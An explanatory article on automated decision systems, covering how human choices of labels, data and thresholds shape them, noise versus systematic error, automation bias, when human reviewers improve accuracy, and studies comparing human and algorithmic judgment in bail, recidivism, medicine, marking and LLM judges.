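# Automation bias and human influence on automated decision systems

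## What automated decision systems are and what is claimed for them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or recommends one to a person who then decides. Courts use such systems to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, welfare agencies to select claims for investigation, hospitals to read scans, and employers to rank job applications. The systems range from complex models fitted to millions of records to points tables short enough to fit on a card. The operator is the person who receives the output and can accept or change it. An override is a decision by the operator that departs from the system's recommendation.

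Supporters of automated decision systems claim that automated decisions contain less error than human ones and are harder for people to sway. Critics answer that people shape a system at many points before it scores anyone. They add that operators tend to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias.

### One case, from label to decision

In an invented example, a city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and wants to find fraud. One claimant, Ana, works changing shifts at a bakery and has moved twice in the past year.

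People begin to affect her case long before anyone opens her file. A project manager has to choose the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The city wants to detect fraud, but it has only what officials recorded, not a list of who committed it. The manager could use court convictions, which are few, or overpayments above €500, which are common but include honest mistakes, and chooses overpayments. A high score will now mean that a claim resembles past overpayments. Claims from people with irregular wages resemble them closely, because pay that varies from week to week is easy to misreport.

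An analyst then gathers the data. Outcomes are known only for claims that somebody investigated, and in this city investigators mostly followed neighbours' tips and a former supervisor's hunches about certain streets. The other claims have no label, so the analyst must either leave them out or count them as honest. The records also contain the clerks' typing mistakes, including a wrong moving date for Ana.

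A developer trains the model by running a procedure that adjusts the weight on each piece of information until the scores match the past labels as closely as possible. The developer also decides which information to use, for example including address changes but excluding nationality, and when the match is good enough. The finished model then calculates a score of 83 out of 100 from Ana's record, which is the only step in which no person acts.

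The director of the benefits office sets the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim for investigation. At a threshold of 80, the system flags 400 claims, which is as many as the investigators can handle. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent and that 100 of those are among the 400 flagged. The other 300 flagged claims come from honest households. The false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the system flags, is then about 3% (300 of 9,800), even though three in four flags are wrong. If the director lowers the threshold to 70, the system might flag 900 claims, 140 of them fraudulent, and the false positive rate rises to nearly 8%. The model is the same in both cases, so whether a claimant with a score of 75 is investigated depends on the staffing budget.

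The last person involved is the operator, a caseworker who sees "83, high risk" on a screen. Only he and the clerk ever see Ana's name. He can accept the recommendation and suspend her payments, or read her payslips and override it. His manager requires a written reason for an override but not for an acceptance, and that rule is another human choice that affects the result. In a fully automated version, there is no caseworker and the payments stop automatically. Whatever outcome the caseworker records will go into the data for next year's model, so the system's decisions shape its own training data, a cycle known as a feedback loop.

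### The claim about error and the claim about influence

The best-known case that automated systems reduce errors is a *Harvard Business Review* article, *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016). *Noise* argues that the main advantage of a formula is its consistency. The same input always gives the same output, whereas a professional's judgment shifts with mood, the weather and the time since the last meal. Even a simple formula has this advantage. The article recommends a "reasoned rule", which gives equal weight to six to eight variables that obviously bear on the outcome and relies on common sense to decide whether each counts for or against. For a loan, assets count in favour and liabilities against, and the lender needs no data on past defaults to build the rule.

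In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extends the argument to government agencies. He adds that algorithms can counteract the cognitive biases that mental shortcuts produce, because they use statistical predictors instead. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he expects gains in accuracy "across a wide range of settings". But he writes in a post of the same title on the Blog of the APA (2023) that although algorithms do better than people over large populations, what will happen in an individual case remains uncertain.

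Politicians have claimed that digital systems resist improper influence. In February 2021, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that "the computer does not take bribes" (*Volodymyr Zelenskyy supports the strategy of digital transformation of Ukraine*, Office of the President of Ukraine, 2021). He was talking about digital public services in general, not AI, and his reason was that digitization reduces contact between citizens and officials. In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that Diella, an AI "minister" for public procurement, would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism (*Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, Tirana Times, 2025).

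Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, point out that officials often face conflicts of interest, while an algorithm has no interests, and fatigue and time pressure do not alter its output. They see the greatest appeal in places where the police and prosecutors who should fight corruption are themselves corrupt, because with no human in the loop, no human decision-maker can tamper with the process. They also warn that power rests with whoever holds the data and the code, and that a government can use an anti-corruption tool against its opponents. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, in *Bribes for bias*, grants that digital services reduce officials' discretion, and with it the opportunities for corruption, but holds that replacing people with AI creates new opportunities for it.

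Ana's case suggests that the claim about influence is stronger for caseworkers than for the people who control the system. Once the city removes the caseworker, a claimant gains nothing by bribing him. But the director can still move the threshold and the developer can still drop a variable. Either change affects thousands of claims at once, with no member of the public there to see it.

Evidence that a system is accurate is not evidence that it is free from human influence, or the reverse, though advocates often conflate the two claims. Nobody can bribe a fair coin, but tossing one is useless for finding fraud. A very accurate model makes few errors but is still wide open to influence if its owner keeps a private list of exempt addresses.

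### Noise and systematic error

Much of the argument about error depends on the distinction between noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, and systematic error, which goes in the same direction across many cases. Kahneman and colleagues explain it with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low has a systematic error but no noise, while a scale is noisy if its reading changes when the same person steps off and straight back on. In public decisions, noise works like a lottery over who handles the file. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) makes this comparison for claimants whose results depend partly on which judge they are assigned.

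An automated decision system can remove inconsistency between decisions but leave systematic error in place. Suppose four claimants in identical circumstances are each entitled to €500 a month, and a different caseworker handles each file.

| Who sets the amount | Amounts | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four caseworkers | €420, €460, €500, €540 | −€20 | 2,400 |
| System trained on the caseworkers' average | €480 every time | −€20 | 400 |
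| System with a badly chosen rule | €440 every time | −€60 | 3,600 |

The last column squares each error and takes the average, a standard measure that counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones. It splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

The noise is the variance, which measures how far the decisions scatter around their own average. For the caseworkers, the squared bias plus the variance is 20² + 2,000 = 2,400. The system trained on their average removes the 2,000 and leaves the 400. By this measure it is much better than the people it replaced, and the claim about error holds. Yet the four claimants together are still €80 a month short, and the one who used to receive the right amount no longer does. On appeal, a second caseworker might have reached a different figure, but running the software again gives the same €480.

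In the bottom row of the table, a rule that is wrong by €60 every time does worse than four people who disagree with one another, so consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy.

Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its inputs or the outcome it predicts are based on discrimination. His claim depends heavily on the algorithm being "properly constructed". In the invented city, the overpayment label and the supervisor's list of streets would both introduce a consistent bias into every score.

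Noise is also easier for an agency to detect than systematic error. Kahneman and colleagues explain that it can be measured without knowing the right answer. Several professionals judge the same file, and the index is the difference between any two judgments as a percentage of their average. Assessments of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. Detecting systematic error requires knowing the correct answer, which may arrive years later or never. A lender rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An agency that tested its new software only for consistency would record an index of zero and miss the €20 shortfall.

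### The ways an operator can go wrong

Many advocates of automation still want a person at the end of the process. Kahneman and colleagues write that people must retain ultimate control and that managers need the authority to override the algorithm in clear-cut cases. *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption*, published by the anti-corruption research centre U4, calls a human decision-maker a prerequisite for just and accurate outcomes and considers some discretion desirable in itself. This is in tension with the claim that automation protects decisions from improper influence, because the best argument for that claim depends on nobody being there to tamper. A person with the power to correct the system's mistakes could also use it to favour a relative.

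It also matters whether the operator uses the override well. Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, and so following it when it is wrong. A diner shows it when he adds up the menu prices correctly, sees a total ten euros higher on the card terminal, and pays without question. One such mistake does not prove bias, because anyone who follows a good but imperfect system will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, emphasise a further element, the discounting of information that contradicts the output.

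The resulting mistakes come in two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver goes past a "road closed" sign because the navigation app says to go straight on. Ana's caseworker makes one if he stops her payments even though the payslips that clear her are in the same folder. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter that says "piece talks" instead of "peace talks" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. A caseworker makes one if he accepts a forged tenancy agreement because the claim scored 12.

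Complacency means checking automation less, usually because it has been reliable for a long time. A cook who trusts the oven timer stops looking through the oven door while chopping vegetables, which does no harm until the timer fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, say that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A caseworker with sixty files has similar competing demands.

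Operators can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting automated advice that is right or better than their own judgment. For example, a caseworker in the benefits office who has seen one wrong flag ruin an honest family may start dismissing all flags, including the correct ones.

### From control rooms to government offices

Concern about the role of human operators in automated systems predates modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control with some examples from the flight deck, argues that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. But designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of trouble. Operators are still left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" for which few people have planned any support.

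The main tasks left to operators are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and knowledge of the plant, both of which fade without regular use. It also requires a sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. An operator who has only been monitoring has none of this, and has to step in when something unusual has happened and the work is hardest. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which a later generation would not have.

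Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Citing vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then someone must notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgment that the company had found inadequate.

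Two recommendations follow that apply directly to decisions about people. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The comparison with a benefits office is not exact. A caseworker usually has time to read a file, but the operator of a failing reactor has no time for that kind of review. However, a fault in a chemical process will eventually produce an abnormal temperature or pressure, while a wrongly suspended payment may be discovered only if the claimant complains and someone listens.

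In the 1990s, as airline cockpits filled with automated aids, psychologists who studied flight crews named automation bias and separated errors of commission from errors of omission. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Riley, divides the wider field into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. It defines misuse as over-reliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped, is close to what later writers call algorithm aversion.

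The idea then spread to other kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues now apply it to medical diagnosis and to people who write with the help of a chatbot. In government, where some people hope software will be incorruptible, Köbis and colleagues apply Bainbridge's point about fading skills to the detection of corruption. They argue that officials who leave this task to a machine may lose the ability to recognise a bribe that is only hinted at.

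## When adding a human reviewer reduces error

A reviewer can correct a system's mistakes but can also replace a right decision with a wrong one. Accuracy rises only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce.

### The break-even point

For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the system's accuracy, h the chance that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, and f the chance that the reviewer overrides a right one. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one, and overriding a right output always gives the wrong one. The final decision is therefore right if the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the system was wrong and the reviewer stepped in:

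joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)h − af, the errors removed minus the errors added. Review raises accuracy only if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one. It is 4 for a system that is 80% accurate, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Suppose a caseworker reviews 10,000 claims and overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, so h/f is 12.

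| | System 80% accurate | System 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 1,200 of 2,000 | 300 of 500 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 400 of 8,000 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Accuracy after review | 88% | 93.25% |

The same caseworker raises the weaker system's accuracy by eight points and lowers the better system's by almost two. The break-even accuracy, above which the caseworker adds more errors than they remove, is 12/13, or about 92%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts noticed 44% of the errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disputed 10% of its correct ratings, which would put their break-even accuracy at about 81%.

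Whether a reviewer reduces error depends on the system's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. In the invented city, the model flagged 300 honest households and missed 100 fraudulent ones, so it was right about 96% of the 10,000 claims. If the caseworker reviewed all of them, accuracy would fall to 93.6%. But only a quarter of the 400 flags were right, so a/(1 − a) is one third for the flags. If the caseworker reviewed only the flags, they would correct 180 wrong ones and overturn 5 correct ones, raising overall accuracy to 97.75%.

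Whether review helps also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose the system's mistakes are wrongful suspensions that leave families without rent money, while a false override lets an overpayment run for another month. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false override, review reduces total harm when h/f exceeds a/(10(1 − a)). For the 95% accurate system, that threshold is 1.9 instead of 19. Counting each false override as one unit of harm, review cuts the total from 5,000 units (500 errors) to 2,475 (200 remaining errors and 475 false overrides), even though accuracy falls. The break-even accuracy rises to about 99.2%. These figures exclude the caseworker's salary.

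### Why reviewers catch less as failures become rare

The calculation holds h fixed while the system improves, but people often miss things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work, where cancer is rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in this later reading. They were looking for tumours rather than software errors, but reviewing a very accurate system is a similar search because its errors are rare.

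*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect as a shift in the searcher's criterion, the amount of evidence needed to report a target. A reviewer who demands more evidence before overriding the system will also make fewer false overrides, so f falls along with h. Inattention has a similar effect. If the caseworker reads only half the files and accepts the system's decision on the rest, h and f both halve and h/f is still 12. This halves his effect on the error rate, whether he was lowering it with a weak system or raising it with an accurate one.

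Research on automation suggests that people don't adjust as they should to a system's reliability, either in how often they catch its errors or in how often they reject its correct outputs. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants, and they still reject too many correct outputs.

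Paying reviewers for accuracy makes the problem worse, because they gain less from checking as the system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who can correct errors but never spoils a right output, which is the formula above with f set to zero. Checking takes effort, and the employer sees only whether the final answer is correct. Suppose that careful reading raises h from zero to 0.6 and that the office pays €1 for each correct decision. If the system errs in 20% of cases, careful reading earns an extra 12 cents per file. If it errs in 1%, the extra is 0.6 cents, and the office would have to pay €20 per correct decision to bring it back to 12 cents. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as errors disappear. Their remedy is to plant wrong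 outputs at a fixed rate and pay a bonus for catching them. The proof assumes a reviewer who weighs only money against effort, so it will overstate the problem for a caseworker who cares about the claimants.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the system

Suppose the system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and the caseworker, working alone, would get 200 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, he would misjudge about 20 of the system's 100 errors and could correct the other 80. If the same confusing files mislead both, he might misjudge 70 of those errors and could correct at most 30 on his own judgment. Their mistakes could also overlap if he learned the job from the supervisor whose hunches shaped the city's training data, because he would find the resulting flags plausible.

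People and AI systems often make errors on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that lesions in screening mammograms that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's forecasting errors correlated positively with those of language models, and that prompting the models to think differently rarely helped. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, and that combining their judgments added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

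According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining people and AI systems did better than either alone because people and AI made different errors. But pooling many diagnoses is different from asking one person to check an output already on the screen. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

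### Measuring reliance

To estimate how people use a system's output, researchers usually have a participant answer, see the output and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers, of which 20 used such a design. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Share of initial disagreements in which the participant adopts the output | Whether the output was right |
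| Over-reliance | Share of wrong outputs that the participant follows (1 − h) | Whether the participant would have made the same mistake alone |
| Under-reliance | Share of right outputs that the participant rejects (f) | The handling of wrong outputs: someone who accepts everything scores a perfect zero |
| Appropriate reliance | Two shares: wrong first answers that the participant corrects after a right output, and right first answers that the participant keeps after a wrong one | Every case in which the first answer and the output agree |
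| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final estimate, divided by distance from first estimate to advice | Whether the final estimate is closer to the truth |

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates. If a caseworker estimates an overpayment at €400, sees the system's figure of €800 and settles on €500, the weight is 100/400, or 0.25. If his first estimate matches the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Studies also calculate over-reliance and under-reliance differently. Some divide by the number of initial disagreements and others do not, so they report different percentages for the same behaviour.

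How often people follow a system is, by itself, a poor measure of whether their review reduces error. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the person rejects only the wrong outputs, but 33.3% if the person rejects only correct ones.

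Over-reliance is harder to measure when the person and the system agree from the start. Suppose the caseworker already suspects Ana, the system flags her, and he stops her payments. The usual measure of over-reliance counts this as a failure, although he might have done the same without the flag. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. But the flag may have stopped him from opening her payslips, and a measure that excludes these cases cannot detect that. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, in which a person treats agreement as independent confirmation even though both judgments rest partly on the same information.

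The two-step design also differs from how most offices work. Ana's caseworker sees "83, high risk" before forming his own view, and nobody records what he would have decided without the score.

### What experiments found on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI that predates today's generative models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, corrected for small samples, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46.

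Two tasks from one of these experiments fit the break-even formula well. The AI was 73% accurate in both, so h/f had to exceed 2.7. People who judged whether hotel reviews were fake scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People who classified birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system.

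The same pattern appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched and coded 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison cannot show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

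### Choosing which cases a person should see

A reviewer can add errors in some cases and prevent them in others, so an office might automate the first group and keep people for the second. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to separate the two groups. It requires a calibrated score x, so that 70% of statements with a score of 0.7 are true. (Ana's 83 is not calibrated, since only a quarter of the claims that scored 80 or more were fraudulent.) The designer measures V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see the score x. Automation would get a share equal to the larger of x and 1 − x right. The rule is to automate cases where that share is higher than V(x) and give the rest to a person.

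The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the score they see, not on its wording or the other cases they receive. If this holds, researchers can predict the results of many other arrangements from one experiment that shows people every score.

Agarwal and colleagues tested it on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with a score from the language model GPT-4o and a link to a Google search. When the score was 0.5, the participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI alone. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. In September, new participants tried five arrangements, shown here with the AI alone for comparison.

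| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the score | 68.9% |
| People, with the exact score | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three coarse scores | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the score | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with the score | 74.9% |

Compared with the AI alone, accuracy fell by a point when people had the final say on every statement and rose by 1.6 points when they decided only the uncertain ones. Showing them the score on those uncertain cases made no measurable difference. The predictions from July were within 1.6 points of all five results. The largest miss was for people without scores, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people.

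The participants' main mistake here was overconfidence in their own information rather than automation bias, though they did spend less time on statements when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting the participants' neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

They then repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, without running a new experiment on people. With web search, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The predicted accuracy was 83.0% if people made every decision after seeing the model's score. The best division of cases between people and the model reached 86.7%, with 13.9% of statements going to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o.

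A benefits office would find the method harder to apply. Fact-checkers have a database of correct answers for statements at every score. The office doesn't know the correct answers for the thousands of claims that nobody investigated, so it could not measure V(x) or calibrate its scores for those claims.

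## Comparisons of human and automated accuracy

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of making predictions from a file. A professional can read the file and form a judgment, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better.

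*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of formulas. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly level, and in those cases the formula still has the advantage on cost. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert, and "equal to" covers a large share of the cases.

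These studies compare ways of combining information, not ways of gathering it. A formula's inputs can include an interviewer's ratings, so an expert may still have to meet the person being assessed.

The formulas have an advantage partly because expert judgment is noisy. Kahneman and colleagues gave the same files to several professionals at each of two financial services firms. Managers expected judgments of the same file to differ by 5% to 10%. On average, two judgments of the same file differed by 48% of their mean at one firm and 60% at the other. Staff with more than five years in the job disagreed about as much as the rest.

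### The bail study and the selective labels problem

In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) examined 758,027 of these decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date.

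The researchers trained a model on data from released defendants to predict who would miss court, using age, current charge and criminal record but not race. They then scored cases outside the training data. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, treating them as if they were low-risk, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

This alone does not prove that the model would choose better, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes they can observe. Suppose two men have identical records, but one arrives in court with his employer and the other is drunk and abusive. The judge releases the first and jails the second. The model has only their records, so it learns from the first man that people with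 such records return to court, and it would release both. If judges often use such clues well, a simulation that releases jailed defendants will overstate how well the model would perform in practice. The invented benefits office also lacks outcomes for the claims that nobody investigated.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using the differences between judges. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and the court's rota gives them similar defendants. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 people:

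| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 150 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 115 |
| Lenient judge's 900, minus the 100 with the highest scores | 800 | 90 |

The model only has to choose 100 more people to jail from the 900 whom the lenient judge released. The outcomes for all 900 are known, so the researchers can count how many of the 100 missed court (here 60) without guessing. The last two rows have the same number of people released, but the model's choice leads to 25 fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's. The model also beat the stricter judges in the real data.

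The study's best-known results show that the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The researchers had to let the model release people whom judges had jailed, and assume that they would behave like released defendants with similar records. These results are therefore less well supported than the comparison with strict judges.

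Judges may also care about outcomes other than attendance, such as violence, so a model that predicts only missed court dates could appear to outperform them while doing worse on what they were trying to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the model could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

They also trained a model to imitate the judges' own release decisions. It did better than the judges, although they had more information. Like the hypothetical system trained on the caseworkers' average, it left out the noise in individual decisions. The study only simulated replacing judges with the model, so it does not show what judges would do if they saw the scores.

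### Laypeople against a recidivism tool

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than untrained people do. COMPAS is a commercial tool used by American courts, and its racial fairness has long been disputed. The researchers took 1,000 defendants from public records in Broward County, Florida, and wrote a short description of each, with seven facts including age, sex, the charge and previous offences. They then paid 400 people online to read 50 descriptions each and predict who would be arrested again within two years.

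Individual participants were right about 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. The majority vote of the 20 people who read each description was right 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

The company behind COMPAS replied that its risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had attributed to it. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, pointed out that the tool had been more accurate than the individual participants, who matched it only as a group of 20. A defendant normally faces one judge, so the comparison with individuals is closer to practice.

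Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. In the original, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which taught them how common reoffending was. Judges don't get this feedback, and may never learn what happened to a defendant. When the researchers removed the feedback, people were much less accurate than the algorithms. People were also less accurate when both they and the algorithms received more detailed information about each defendant, and in all three of the other datasets tested.

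The gap looked largest for violent crime, where COMPAS was right nearly 90% of the time and people without feedback about 60%. But only about 11% of these defendants were arrested for a violent offence, so predicting "no" every time would be right 89% of the time. Most of the gap came from people predicting violence far too often, and it is weak evidence of whether COMPAS could tell who was dangerous.

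The replies provide good evidence that algorithms predict reoffending better than people do in realistic conditions. They do not refute Dressel and Farid's other result, that a formula with two inputs matched the commercial product. Meehl would have expected roughly this. The result also means that the tool's advantage over a person came from applying a few obvious facts consistently.

### Current systems in medicine and education

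Studies of medical diagnosis avoid part of the bail problem because researchers can choose cases in which doctors eventually established the answer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, argue about them and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises that start with little information. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals only the information requested.

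Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, adds that physicians without textbooks or internet searches got only 22% of the hard cases right. Access to references cut the system's lead from 61 percentage points to 47, which shows how much such comparisons depend on the conditions under which people are tested.

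Park also reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. That objection makes it harder to explain the gap on typical emergencies, since generalists see such patients all the time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients and that a hospital study is planned. Another 2026 *Science* study did include real emergency department cases. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), it found that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently outperformed physicians.

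AI did less well at marking essays. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* describes a Cambridge-led test of three early-2026 models on psychology exam scripts from three British universities. The models' combined mark fell in the same degree band as the official human mark for 63% of scripts at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. Agreement at Cambridge was close to what would be expected between two human markers, but it was lower at the other two universities.

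The models gave fewer high marks and fewer low marks than people did. On average, they marked an essay several points lower if a person had given it 75, and several points higher if a person had given it 50. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, said in a statement from the University of Cambridge (2026) that grading with AI "underestimates brilliance". Noise in the human marks could explain some of this. An essay may get 75 partly because it is good and partly because the marker was generous, and a second person would tend to mark it lower too. Noise does not explain why the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer or used a wider vocabulary. Length and vocabulary had almost no relation to the human marks.

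### How often a language model changes its decision

Unlike a points table, a language model may give different outputs for the same input, because it normally generates text partly at random. Even with the randomness setting at zero, small differences in how the computer runs the calculation can change the output. The claim that machines are free of noise therefore needs testing for language models.

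Most of the 2026 tests use models as judges that grade other models' answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small, older models changed their verdict on repeated runs about 14% of the time, and one of them did so 56% of the time on a single question. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons, with randomness set to zero, and the model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the comparisons. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 cases eight times each, and the model gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of the cases. These figures suggest that newer models are more consistent, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

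Verdicts that change between runs tend to be in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a specialised model that gives a probability with each verdict. On a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once in five runs, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In a benefits office, most of the remaining inconsistency would therefore affect the claimants nearest the threshold.

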